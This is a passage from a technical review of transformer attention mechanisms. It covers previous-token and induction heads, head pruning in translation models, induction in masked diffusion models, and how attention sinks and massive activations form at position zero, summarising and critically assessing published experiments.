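Singh and colleagues' model went through a similar first stage. Before its loss suddenly fell, it gave the two labels in the input about equal probability and was right half the time. It had learned to output labels from the context, but not which one to choose. The researchers also found that three parts of the model that develop smoothly, including the one that copies the label to the output, could together produce the sudden fall.

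The proof makes strong assumptions: all weights start at zero, only the three numbers can change, the input vectors are orthogonal, and the final item always matches the last pair in the list. In this task, attending to the previous position also helps only with induction. In ordinary language, knowing the previous token helps predict common phrases and words split into several tokens from the start of training, so a previous-token head could form earlier.

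### Chains of one-step heads

The simple circuit cannot choose between two continuations of the same token. In a newspaper article that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues examined, "Newport Folk Festival" appears first. At the next "Newport", the model predicts "Folk", but the article continues with "Jazz". A model needs more context than the current token to do better than repeating an earlier continuation.

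Previous-token heads in successive layers can carry information across more than one token. In the sequence A B C, a head in one layer copies information about A into B's position. A previous-token head in a later layer can then copy information about both A and B into C's position. A chain of n such heads can therefore reach n tokens back, but the signal weakens with each step. If each head gives the previous token a weight of 0.9 and otherwise copies at full strength, the signal falls to 0.81 of its original strength after two steps and 0.35 after ten.

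Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because its combined attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. They suggest that virtual heads may explain why heads that attend exactly two tokens back are less common than previous-token heads. In their own two-layer model, virtual heads made little difference to the loss, so the better evidence for chains comes from larger models.

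Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested this with sequences in which one token of context isn't enough to predict the next. They arranged a small set of random tokens in several orders and repeated the resulting blocks in random order. With the blocks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", for example, "c" is followed by "a" in the second block and by "b" in the third. An induction head that attends to every token that has followed "c" therefore doesn't clearly favor one prediction. It has to use the earlier tokens to identify the current block.

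In all the models tested, some induction heads learned to pick the continuation from the right kind of block as the sequence went on. These heads were in later layers, while induction heads in earlier layers attended to all the continuations. Ablating all the induction heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced the models' predictions to chance, while ablating the same number of other heads did little damage.

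Two heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B show where the extra context could come from. Head 13-4 (layer 13, head 4) attends to the previous token, and head 14-8 attends to a run of several preceding tokens. A simple classifier could use either head's output, averaged over a block, to detect with more than 90 per cent accuracy whether that block was the same as the one before it. A head that passed on only the previous token's identity could not provide that information, because every block contains the same tokens.

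Saanum and colleagues then set the output of head 13-4 to zero and measured the effect on induction head 14-3, in the next layer. On average over 84 random sequences, head 14-3 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for those from the right block.

This is good evidence that a head with a plain one-step pattern can carry much more than the previous token. It also fits the redundancy in smaller models, since other heads could still supply the simple mark that 14-3 needs to find continuations. Setting an output to zero can disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the missing information, but such general damage would probably have harmed both abilities. The experiment shows that 13-4 passes on context, but not which earlier heads collected it.

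The researchers also ablated every head from which the classifier could identify repeated blocks with more than 85 per cent accuracy. Predictions became much worse in all the Qwen2.5 models, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads had a much smaller effect. The group selected by accuracy included heads with several kinds of pattern, so this larger experiment provides less evidence about one-step heads in particular.

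Induction heads also use context in ordinary sentences. One prompt mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, and returns to the Alamo before ending in "San". Head 19-3 of Qwen2.5-1.5B attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while the early head 2-3 attended to both about equally. The pattern held across 32 prompts, but Saanum and colleagues did not remove head 13-4 in this test. The deciding clue in such a sentence can be many tokens away, and content-based heads may then be more useful than a chain.

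### Joining the pieces of a word

Words split into several tokens need the same kind of copying over a shorter distance. In "interpretability", the second token is "ability", which means something different by itself. A head that copies "interpret" one step forward lets later layers treat the two tokens as one word. The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the halves of years and long words has the right attention pattern for this, as do the local-window heads in GPT-2's first layer.

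A feed-forward neuron can complete the step. Let $x$ be 1 if the current token is "ability" and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be 1 if the mark from the previous token is "interpret". A neuron that computes

$$\max(0,\; x + y - 1)$$

is active only when both are present. Its output can then add the meaning of the whole word to the residual stream. In a causal model this can happen only at the last piece, because "interpret" cannot attend to "ability". In an encoder, either piece can read the other.

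A fixed-offset head operates the same way regardless of word boundaries. At "ability" in "the ability", it still copies "the", and the neuron stays inactive. The survey of transformer mechanisms by Ferrando and colleagues describes more selective heads, called subword-joining heads, which attend only to earlier pieces of the current word. These heads have to respond to content as well as distance, since the same offset can fall inside or outside the word.

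When a word is split into three or more tokens, combining them takes either a chain of previous-token heads across layers or a head that attends to several earlier tokens. In a three-token word, a single previous-token head brings only the second token's information to the third. A head that attends equally to both earlier tokens would bring information from both but lose their order, while unequal weights would preserve some of it. Attention patterns alone can't establish that a model uses any of these routes, which would require removing the head and checking whether later layers still recognise the word.

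Words split into several tokens also provide some of the clearest examples of what induction heads do. Elhage and colleagues point to the tokens that make up "Dursley" and "Potters" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. Once a name has appeared, its first token is a strong clue to the rest when the name recurs.

### Both neighbours in diffusion models

Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They have no causal mask, so a token can attend to its neighbours on both sides. But every masked position starts with the same mask embedding, so an induction head there has no current token to match.

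Catruna and Radoi (2026) found in *Induction in Both Directions* that these models use the neighbours instead. Suppose the text contains "X A Y" and, elsewhere, "X [mask] Y". A previous-token head in the first layer writes X into the positions of both A and the mask, and a next-token head writes Y into both. Induction heads in the next layer match the X and Y written at the two positions and copy A to the masked position. In the ordinary circuit, a previous-token head needs to write only to the key's position, but here it needs to write to the query's position as well.

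They trained small attention-only models with two or three layers and tested them on 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 again. The induction score is how much the repetition raises the log probability of the correct token, measured in nats. An increase of one nat makes the token about 2.7 times as probable. In the first model type below, the two-layer diffusion models with normalisation removed for easier analysis, ablating either kind of neighbour head reduced the score by about half or more.

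| Two-layer model | Score when the answer is earlier | Drop without the previous-token head | Drop without the next-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 3.59 | 2.10 | 2.11 |
| Run B | 3.54 | 2.07 | 1.62 |
| Run C | 3.88 | 2.47 | 1.88 |

The models did about equally well when the matching passage came later in the text. Each of the three three-layer models also had one dominant previous-token head and one dominant next-token head, although the head numbers varied between runs.

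A second test set the two routes against each other. For the query "X [mask] Y", one passage matched only on the left and supported answer A, while another matched only on the right and supported answer B. The models gave A and B nearly equal probability. Ablating the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and ablating the next-token head shifted it towards A. Each route can therefore influence the answer without the other.

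The diffusion models' advantage comes from reading the tokens on both sides. The two-layer diffusion model scored 4.39 when the neighbouring tokens on both sides were visible, compared with 3.46 for a matched left-to-right model. The diffusion model's score fell to 2.23 when only the left neighbours were visible.

Weaker heads that attend two steps to either side also contribute. The score was 2.28 when the passages matched for one token on each side of the answer, and 4.29 when they matched for two. Matching more tokens added almost nothing, so these models effectively compare windows of five tokens. This suits random sequences, where two neighbours on each side usually identify a passage. Natural text is more repetitive, and larger diffusion models with feed-forward blocks may well use other methods.

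### Pruning heads from a translation model

Researchers noticed that heads that attend to neighbouring words matter in translation before they described the induction circuit. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied models that translated English into Russian, German and French. Each model had an encoder to read the English sentence, with 48 heads in six layers of eight, and a decoder to write the translation.

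The researchers first ranked the encoder heads by relevance. They traced the score of the word the model chose back through the network and divided it among the heads in each layer. In every layer, a few heads received a much larger share than the others, and most of these concentrated their attention on a single word.

Many of the top heads were positional under the study's 90 per cent rule. All of these attended to the word just before or just after the current one, and their largest weight averaged above 0.8. Other important heads followed grammatical relations. To count as syntactic, a head had to find the related word at least 10 per cent more accurately than a rule that always picked the relation's most common offset. In one English–Russian model, the best head linked verbs to their objects with 78 per cent accuracy, against 41 per cent for the fixed offset. For linking nouns to their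 adjectives, the fixed offset did nearly as well as the best head, with 72 per cent accuracy against 74.

The most relevant head in the first layer tended to attend to the rarest word in the sentence, so it was neither positional nor syntactic. In the model trained on film and television subtitles, it did so in 66 per cent of sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon word.

Relevance scores assign credit but don't show what happens when a head is gone, so Voita and colleagues also pruned the models. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates:

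$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{h} \big(1 - P(g_h = 0)\big).$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. By the end of training, almost every gate was fully open or fully closed, so the researchers could delete the heads whose gates were closed. When they pruned only the encoder, they kept the decoder fixed so that it couldn't compensate for the missing heads.

BLEU measures translation quality from 0 to 100 by the overlap between a model's translations and human ones. On WMT, a standard translation dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the English–Russian model's BLEU score by only 0.15. On the simpler subtitle data, removing 44 lowered the score by 0.25.

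The heads that attend to adjacent words and those that follow grammatical relations were pruned last. With 17 encoder heads left, the subtitle model still had every type of head the researchers had identified. As pruning continued, some functions moved to other heads, and positional heads began to follow grammatical relations as well. A surviving head may therefore have learned a new function during pruning, and its survival does not prove that its original pattern was all the model needed.

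The researchers then pruned the whole English–Russian model, including the decoder's own self-attention and the heads through which the decoder reads the source sentence. On WMT, the full model had 48 heads of each kind, 144 in total, and scored 29.6 BLEU. The table shows how far the smaller models were from that score:

| Heads left in total | Encoder, decoder, decoder-to-encoder | Change in BLEU after pruning | Change in BLEU when trained from scratch with those heads |
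|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 14, 31, 30 | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| 58 | 12, 21, 25 | −0.24 | −0.65 |
| 36 | 8, 13, 15 | −0.54 | −1.04 |
| 26 | 5, 9, 12 | −0.70 | −1.19 |

The encoder lost heads fastest, and the decoder-to-encoder heads were the hardest to remove. The last column shows that training with many heads and then pruning works better than starting with few, so extra heads can help during training even if the finished model doesn't need them. Singh and colleagues found a milder version of this in their much smaller task, where a model with one second-layer head eventually learned the solution but took longer.

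### Replacing learned attention with fixed patterns

If the surviving positional heads only attend to a neighbouring word, a designer could fix the pattern in advance instead of training it. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020), Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann replaced all but one head in each encoder layer with fixed patterns, such as attention to the current, previous or next token. Translation quality stayed about the same, and with little training data it rose by up to 3 BLEU.

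*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) went further and replaced every self-attention head in both the encoder and the decoder with a fixed bell-shaped pattern centred on or near the current word. BLEU fell only slightly across four language pairs. Hard-coding the decoder-to-encoder heads as well lowered BLEU a lot, but using a single learned head of that kind recovered much of the loss. Those heads were also the hardest to remove in the pruning experiments.

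Neither experiment removed the heads. A fixed pattern replaces only the queries and keys, while the values and output matrix still learn what to move. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 13-4 attends so consistently to the previous token that a hard-coded one-step shift would reproduce its pattern almost exactly. But removing its output left the next layer's induction head unable to choose the right context. A test that finds a head's pattern or average output easy to predict, such as the mean-field ranking, therefore can't show that later heads don't depend on that head.

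The translation results also don't carry over directly to large language models. In a translation model with all self-attention fixed, the learned decoder-to-encoder heads can still attend to source words based on their content. A standard language model has only self-attention, so fixing all of it would remove the induction heads too. Fixing only the previous-token heads is more plausible, but neither translation study tested this in a large language model.

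Olsson and colleagues modified small language models so that each head could blend every token's key with the key of the token before it, in a proportion learned during training. This builds information about the previous token into each key, without a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models formed induction heads, which they normally can't do, and deeper models formed them earlier in training.

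## How position zero comes to attract attention

A position-zero head can't find its target at a fixed distance, as a previous-token head can, because the first token is one step farther away with each successive query. ALiBi penalises distant tokens more, so the first token gets the largest penalty. Even so, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that about a fifth of the heads in a small ALiBi model gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention. The proportion of such heads was slightly lower in a matching RoPE model.

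The best-supported explanation is that early layers put the first token into a state unlike any other token's, and later heads attend to it because of that state. Peng and colleagues traced the process in Llama 3.1 8B and named the two layers responsible the P0-Sink Circuit. "P0" means position zero, and an attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Position zero attends only to itself, so its attention output contains nothing from other tokens. Feed-forward blocks turn this small difference into a very large vector that points in nearly the same direction for every text. The key computed from this vector matches the queries in later heads, so those heads attend to position zero.

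### An unmixed attention output

Averaging several vectors usually gives a shorter one, because the parts in which they differ partly cancel. Peng and colleagues estimate the effect with a simple model in which every value vector has length one and the same cosine $\alpha$ with a shared direction $u$:

$$v_i = \alpha u + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\; s_i .$$

The $s_i$ are independent random vectors of length one, perpendicular to $u$. Two different values therefore have an expected dot product of $\alpha^2$. If a head's output is $c = \sum_i p_i v_i$, with attention weights $p_i$, then

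$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c\rVert^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 + \alpha^2 \sum_{i \ne j} p_i p_j = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

The last step uses the fact that the weights add up to one. At position zero the only weight is 1, so the output has length 1 whatever $\alpha$ is. If $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the output for a token that averages two values equally has length $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5}$, or about 0.79. For ten values the length is $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.1}$, or about 0.57, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of values grows.

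The measured lengths do fall in this way. Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token, ran 1,024 texts through three Llama models and measured the output of the first attention layer:

| Model | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 8 | Position 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 1.05 |

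The differences in length are small, though, especially between neighbours. In the 1B model, position zero's output is only 1 per cent longer than position 1's. In *The Singular Anchor*, Khalil compared the first few tokens in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models and found that the first receives far more attention than those just after it. Length alone is unlikely to produce such a large difference in attention.

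In the same model, the part that differs between tokens gives a clearer signal. Averaging shrinks this part but leaves the shared part $\alpha u$ unchanged. With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the differing part has a length of 0.87 at position zero and 0.27 in a ten-token average, a ratio of more than three. This contrast has to come from heads that spread their attention, because heads that attend to a single token, such as sharp previous-token heads, have $\sum p_i^2$ close to 1 at every position.

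Averaging makes the later tokens more alike, while position zero's output depends more on which token is there. In Peng and colleagues' equations, the ten-token average has a cosine of 0.88 with $u$, but position zero's output has a cosine of only 0.5. These values don't support one part of their explanation, the suggestion that an unmixed output keeps its direction more reliably from text to text. The fixed direction must therefore come from later processing, and the evidence points to the feed-forward blocks.

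### From a small difference to a massive activation

In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fed random tokens to Llama-2-7B and found that the attention output varied far more across inputs at position zero than at later positions. A feed-forward block processes one vector at a time, so it can respond to a vector that lies unusually far from the average, but not to the variance itself.

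In layer 1, counting from zero, one neuron does so very strongly. Each neuron in Llama's feed-forward blocks has two sets of input weights, $g$ and $u'$, and computes

$$\text{SiLU}(x \cdot g)\,(x \cdot u'),$$

where SiLU is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Neuron 7890 has exceptionally large weights in both sets. The first token's vector lines up with its gate weights $g$ and produces a huge activation, while later tokens barely activate it. Most of the neuron's output weights are close to zero, so it writes this activation into only a few dimensions of the residual stream, including dimension 2533.

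The product can make a modest difference so large because, once the gate is open, doubling the part of the input that lies along the neuron's weights roughly quadruples the output. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive a similar quadratic form in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They report that a single channel in the input to one feed-forward block controls whether a token develops extreme values, and that this channel is the same for every input to a given model.

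Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already described the result in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They define a massive activation as a value above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median size in its layer. In Llama-2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. These activations appear in only two dimensions, 1415 and 2533, and neuron 7890 writes to the second. They emerge in layer 1, stay nearly constant through the middle of the model and shrink in the last few layers.

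Massive activations can also occur outside position zero. Llama-2-13B and GPT-2 have them only at the first token, but Llama-2-7B also has them at the first full stop or line break, and Mixtral-8x7B also has them at punctuation and words such as "and" and "of". Tokens other than the first can therefore reach a similar state even though they attend to earlier tokens.

Sun and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B needs its massive activations by setting them to zero at the layer where they first appear. Although there are at most four of these values in a text, perplexity became too large to measure, and average accuracy on five question-answering tasks fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did not hurt performance. Setting the massive activations to their average over 100 texts left both measures almost unchanged. This suggests that they work as constants,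 which is relevant to whether position zero can store a text's context.

In Llama-2-13B, the vector appears two layers later. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found that the feed-forward block in layer 3 writes it almost entirely into "dark" directions, the 5 per cent of directions that least affect which word the model predicts. It stays there until the last few layers erase it and write the model's prediction for the first word of a text.

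Cancedda checked that these directions matter mainly at BOS. When only BOS's vector was filtered, the loss stayed high until the filter let the dark directions through, then dropped abruptly. Cancedda also swapped the filtered directions between texts, which changed every token except BOS, whose vector is the same in every text. In that case, restoring the dark directions did not cause an abrupt drop in loss.

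Peng and colleagues give a reason why a very large vector would be useful for training. Llama rescales each vector before every attention and feed-forward step, so these steps receive its direction but not its length. A small change $\delta$ to a vector $x$ changes the rescaled vector by about

$$\frac{\delta_\perp}{r(x)},$$

where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the change perpendicular to $x$ and $r(x)$ is the root mean square of its entries. The larger the vector, the less each training update can turn it. The same arithmetic applies to what later layers add. A perpendicular vector of length 5 turns one of length 10 by 27 degrees, but one of length 2,600 by only 0.1 degrees.

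### What the later heads match

The rescaling step also makes the first token's key almost constant. Suppose one entry $\lambda$ in dimension $c$ is so large that the other $d-1$ entries hardly matter. The root mean square is then about $|\lambda|/\sqrt{d}$, and dividing by it gives

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x_0) \approx \pm\sqrt{d}\,\gamma_c\, e_c ,$$

where $\gamma_c$ is a learned scale and $e_c$ is a vector with 1 in dimension $c$ and 0 elsewhere. The exact value of $\lambda$ has dropped out, so 2,600 and 5,200 produce the same result. Multiplying by a head's key matrix selects row $c$ of that matrix. The key at position zero is therefore nearly the same for every text, apart from its sign and scale.

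Li and colleagues found that, after the rescaling in layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, dimension 2533 is about 263 times the average size of an entry. They compared the resulting key with the main direction of each head's query matrix. In heads where the two lined up closely, almost every token's query had a positive dot product with the key.

Gu and colleagues found the same kind of match in Llama 3 8B. The first token's keys have smaller norms than other tokens' keys, which by itself would lower its logits. Its logits are still high because its keys point in nearly the same direction as most queries. RoPE rotates the key and the queries by different amounts, so a match that holds across long distances has to rely mainly on planes that rotate slowly.

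A head that works like this has a content-based mechanism, if "content" includes what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Its effect is positional because, in most texts, only the first token has the state it matches. The permutation test of Urrutia and colleagues would class it as symbolic, since the high logit would move with the vector to a new position. Induction heads also match information from an earlier layer, but that information identifies a particular token, while the state at position zero is almost the same whatever the token.

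### Separating the state from the position

If the later heads match a state, a token with that state should become a sink even in the middle of the text. Li and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B by changing the mask so that the token at position 10 could attend only to itself, while later tokens could still attend to it. The token immediately became a sink, although its position index was still 10. The result was the same in Llama 3 8B.

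This result is easy to interpret with RoPE, which rotates only queries and keys. A token that attends only to itself therefore passes on the same value at any position. If the mask applies in every layer, the token at position 10 has exactly the vector it would have had at position zero.

By the same reasoning, the sink should survive if we shift only the first token's RoPE index by a few positions. The token's attention weight on itself would still be 1, so its residual stream would stay the same in every layer. Only the angle between its key and later queries would change, and such a small shift barely rotates the slow planes.

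In a second experiment, Li and colleagues left the mask alone and changed the attention output $o$ at position 10 directly:

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average value vector over many random tokens. Raising $\lambda$ exaggerates how the token differs from this average. Doing so turned the token into a sink, while multiplying the whole output by the same $\lambda$ did not. Both changes can make the vector longer, but only the first changes its direction, because it alters the balance between the shared and individual parts. This agrees with the simple model, in which the individual part distinguishes position zero much better than total length does.

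Gu and colleagues ran an even clearer test by filling an input with copies of a single token. The average of identical vectors is that same vector, so in a RoPE model every copy has the same state as the token at position zero. The researchers measured the sink rate, the percentage of heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. With ordinary text, the sink rate was 92 per cent in Llama-2-7B and 99 per cent in Llama 3 8B. With repeated tokens, it fell to zero in both, because the copies shared the attention. Heads that attended to the position itself would still have favoured the first copy.

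In GPT-2 XL, the sink rate fell only from 77 to 62 per cent. GPT-2 adds a different position embedding to each copy, so the copies don't have identical vectors.

### The query-bias route in GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, show that the smallest GPT-2 model relies on its position embeddings to form the sink. Because of GPT-2's query bias $b_Q$, the logit between query $i$ and key $j$ includes the term

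$$b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K),$$

which doesn't depend on the query token. If it is large for one key, every query gets a push towards that key. The query bias that helps first-layer heads favour nearby tokens has a different effect in later layers, where it favours position zero.

The first layer's feed-forward block turns the position-zero embedding into a vector with three massive activations, in dimensions 138, 378 and 447. In later layers, the key made from this vector points in much the same direction as the query bias, while the keys for all other positions tend to point away from the query bias.

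Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this explanation on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. They measured how much attention the second half of each passage gave to the first token, averaged over all heads in eight layers. They left out the first three layers and the last, where the sink is weaker.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first token | Percentage of original |
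|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100 |
| Give the first token the second position's embedding | 0.017 | 3.0 |
| Remove all position embeddings | 0.099 | 17.5 |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 | 44.7 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3 |
| Zero the key weights for the three massive dimensions | 0.367 | 65.2 |
| Zero the key weights for three random dimensions | 0.563 | 100 |

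The second row shows a direct test of position, which the Llama experiments lack. The first token still attends only to itself, but with the wrong position embedding it gets about half the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. So in GPT-2, being first under the causal mask isn't enough to make a token attract strong attention without the embedding for position zero.

After the first feed-forward block, the later heads depend on what the block has computed from the original embedding and no longer on the embedding itself. When Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the position signals of the first two tokens just after the block had transformed them, attention to the first token fell to 6 per cent of its original level. When they swapped the raw embeddings at the same point instead, attention stayed at 99 per cent.

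None of these components is necessary for sinks in general. Llama models have sinks without a query bias, and Gu and colleagues trained a model without position encodings whose sink rate was 20 per cent, slightly above the rate with RoPE. Even in GPT-2, removing the query bias leaves attention to the first token well above an even share, so other components must contribute.

### Removing BOS from Llama and Mistral

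Llama models normally have a BOS token at position zero, so their sinks could depend on its embedding instead of its position. Earlier work had measured the effect of removing BOS by averaging over all layers, which hides where the change occurs. Peng and colleagues recalculated the sink rate after leaving out the first layer, then the first two, and so on. Working backwards from their averages gives approximate rates for the first two layers individually:

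| Model | BOS | Layer 0 (%) | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 onwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Present | 37 | 99 | 95.4 |
| | Removed | 0 | 0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Present | 64 | 100 | 91.5 |
| | Removed | 0 | 0 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Present | 78 | 100 | 96.7 |
| | Removed | 0 | 0 | 96.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Present | 62 | 99 | 87.9 |
| | Removed | 0 | 2 | 1.9 |

With BOS present, its embedding identifies position zero from the start, and many heads in the Llama models attend to it in layer 0. Without BOS, no sink appears in the first two layers, but nearly every head in layer 2 has one. We would expect this delay if identifying position zero and amplifying its vector takes two layers. Xu found no first-token heads in layers 0 or 1 of any model tested, which is also consistent with the delay.

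The depth at which the attention sink forms varies by model. It takes about two layers in these Llama models, but in Qwen3-4B the first token's vector grows sharply around layer 6 or 7, and the sink becomes prominent at the same depth.

In Mistral, by contrast, the sink at position zero almost disappears in every layer when BOS is removed. Mistral's loss also falls slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, whereas removing BOS raises the loss of Llama 3.2 1B from 3.22 to 3.32. *House of Cards* (2024) reports a matching difference in massive activations. Without BOS, Mistral has them at the first full stop but not at an ordinary word that starts the input. With BOS at the start, they appear at BOS instead of the full stop. Mistral without BOS may therefore still have a sink at a later position.

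Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding-window attention, which prevents most later tokens in a long text from attending to the first token. The model therefore gains less from learning to recognise position zero, and it can learn the embedding of BOS instead. The two families also differ in other ways, and Peng and colleagues didn't train matching models with and without a window.

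Gu and colleagues varied the window width in small models. Narrow windows prevented sinks, while models with wide enough windows still formed one at the first token of the text. Queries whose window no longer included that token usually had no sink at the oldest token in the window. A sliding window can therefore weaken the sink at position zero, but it doesn't always prevent one. It remains uncertain why Mistral depends so completely on BOS.

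### When training produces a sink

Gu and colleagues trained many versions of a Llama-style model with about 60 million parameters, not counting its word embeddings. The standard version saw 5 billion tokens over 20,000 training steps. Its sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the final sink rate was 18 per cent. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened the sink, even with extra steps to compensate. Repeating a much smaller set of texts for the same number of steps prevented the sink from forming. They found that overfitting didn't explain its absence.

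Weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, had a less regular effect. The sink rate was 15 per cent without it and 41 per cent at a strength of 0.5. The rate fell to 6 per cent at a strength of 2 and was close to zero at 5, but the model also learned much less well with such strong decay. A sink can therefore form without weight decay, although a moderate amount encourages it.

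The sink also moved when Gu and colleagues changed the opening tokens of each training text. Replacing the first token with a random one raised its sink rate to 27 per cent, further evidence that the token's meaning isn't important. When the first two tokens were random, the sink moved to the second, which had a rate of 14 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the first. When the same token was always in second or third place, the sink formed there.

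The two-layer explanation doesn't predict these shifts, because a token in second or third place can attend to earlier tokens. A fixed token is easy to recognise by its embedding, as BOS is in Mistral. The shift to a random second token is harder to explain. These results suggest that the sink usually forms at position zero because that position is always visible and easy to identify, but that training can make another token the sink.

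Gu and colleagues also removed the sink from position zero by giving each head an extra learned key with a value vector of zero, so attending to it added nothing to the output. The sink rate was 73 per cent on this key and fell to zero on the first token. Massive activations disappeared, and the loss stayed about the same. When the extra key had a large fixed value vector instead, attention moved back to the first token.

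The requirement that attention weights add up to one also contributes to the sink. Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, reduced the sink rate to 0.4 per cent. Dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum brought it back to 30 per cent. In models with 1 billion parameters, the rate fell from 45 per cent with softmax to 2.5 per cent with sigmoid attention, and the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

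Li and colleagues kept the softmax but rescaled each head's output to a standard size. If the difference between position zero's unmixed output and the averages at later positions helps create the sink, reducing that difference should weaken the sink. In a model with 152 million parameters, the sink did weaken, and validation loss fell from 2.781 to 2.742 on average over four runs. But the rescaling changes every head's contribution at every position, so the lower loss can't be attributed to the weaker sink alone.

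### Does an earlier sink make a better model?

Peng and colleagues used the mechanism to design two training methods meant to help the sink form sooner without adding parameters. The first drops the training loss at BOS, where the model's only task is to predict how texts usually begin. They argue that this task interferes with turning position zero into a sink. The second, called Force-sink Masking, reserves 16 of the residual stream's 2,048 dimensions for position zero and the rest for all other tokens, which makes position zero easy to recognise in every layer.

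The experiments compared both methods with an ordinary transformer and with gated attention, which multiplies the attention output by a learned gate. The gate can reduce that output directly, which makes a sink less necessary. All the models had around 1.4 billion parameters. Those without a gate had wider feed-forward blocks to make up for the parameters the gate adds.

The first three columns of results show average accuracy on five language tasks after training on 20 billion tokens, each at a different learning rate. The last column shows the same average after training on 100 billion tokens. The averages leave out a sixth task, Lambada, on which all three alternatives beat the ordinary transformer in all four settings.

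| Model | 20B, rate 0.0003 | 20B, rate 0.0004 | 20B, rate 0.0005 | 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 52.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 61.6 |
| Gated attention | 54.6 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 61.6 |
| Force-sink Masking | 54.6 | 55.4 | 55.9 | 61.1 |
| No loss at BOS | 53.9 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

After 20 billion tokens, all three alternatives beat the ordinary transformer at every learning rate. Force-sink Masking did about as well as gated attention, even though its sink rate was above 70 per cent and gated attention's was below 1 per cent, so a stronger sink alone can't explain why these models did better.

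Peng and colleagues conclude that a higher sink rate consistently goes with better performance, but their other results don't support this either. The ordinary transformer was most accurate at the learning rate where its sink rate was lowest, 33 per cent. At the two lower learning rates, dropping the loss at BOS improved accuracy and reduced the sink rate.

The advantage also largely disappeared with more training. After 100 billion tokens, the ordinary transformer and gated attention were level, and both of the new methods scored slightly lower. A version of Force-sink Masking with 32 reserved dimensions reached 61.9, a small lead given that the ordinary transformer's score ranged from 61.4 to 61.9 over its last three saved versions. All the runs used the same random seed, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the results would vary by chance. Peng and colleagues state that their methods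 consistently outperform the ordinary transformer in the longer runs, but these figures don't support that claim.

The longer runs may instead show that an ordinary model eventually catches up. In a separate comparison of ordinary transformers, between 20 billion and 100 billion tokens, the sink rate rose from 36 to 77 per cent with BOS and from 10 to 80 per cent without it. BOS seems to make the sink form sooner, but accuracy on the language tasks was similar with and without it.

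Force-sink Masking also shows that a sink can form without massive activations. The masked models had higher sink rates than the ordinary transformer, but the vectors in their residual streams were much smaller. Ordinary Llama models make position zero easy to match by giving it a large vector. When the architecture already sets that position apart, the heads can attend to it without a large vector.

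## Attending to position zero as a way to switch a head off

A head's attention weights always add up to one, so a head can't stop attending when the text contains nothing relevant. But it can put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, so that it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers call this a no-operation, or no-op.

Suppose that ordinary value vectors have length 1 and that an average of many of them has length 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly then has an output of length 0.5, even if none of those tokens is relevant. If the head instead gives 95 per cent of its attention to position zero, whose value has length 0.05, and spreads the remaining 5 per cent over the other tokens, position zero contributes $0.95 \times 0.05 \approx 0.048$ and the other tokens contribute $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$. The output can't be longer than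 0.073, about a seventh of its length with even attention. This reduction depends on position zero having a small value. If that value had length 1, the same weights would give an output of about 0.95, larger than with even attention.

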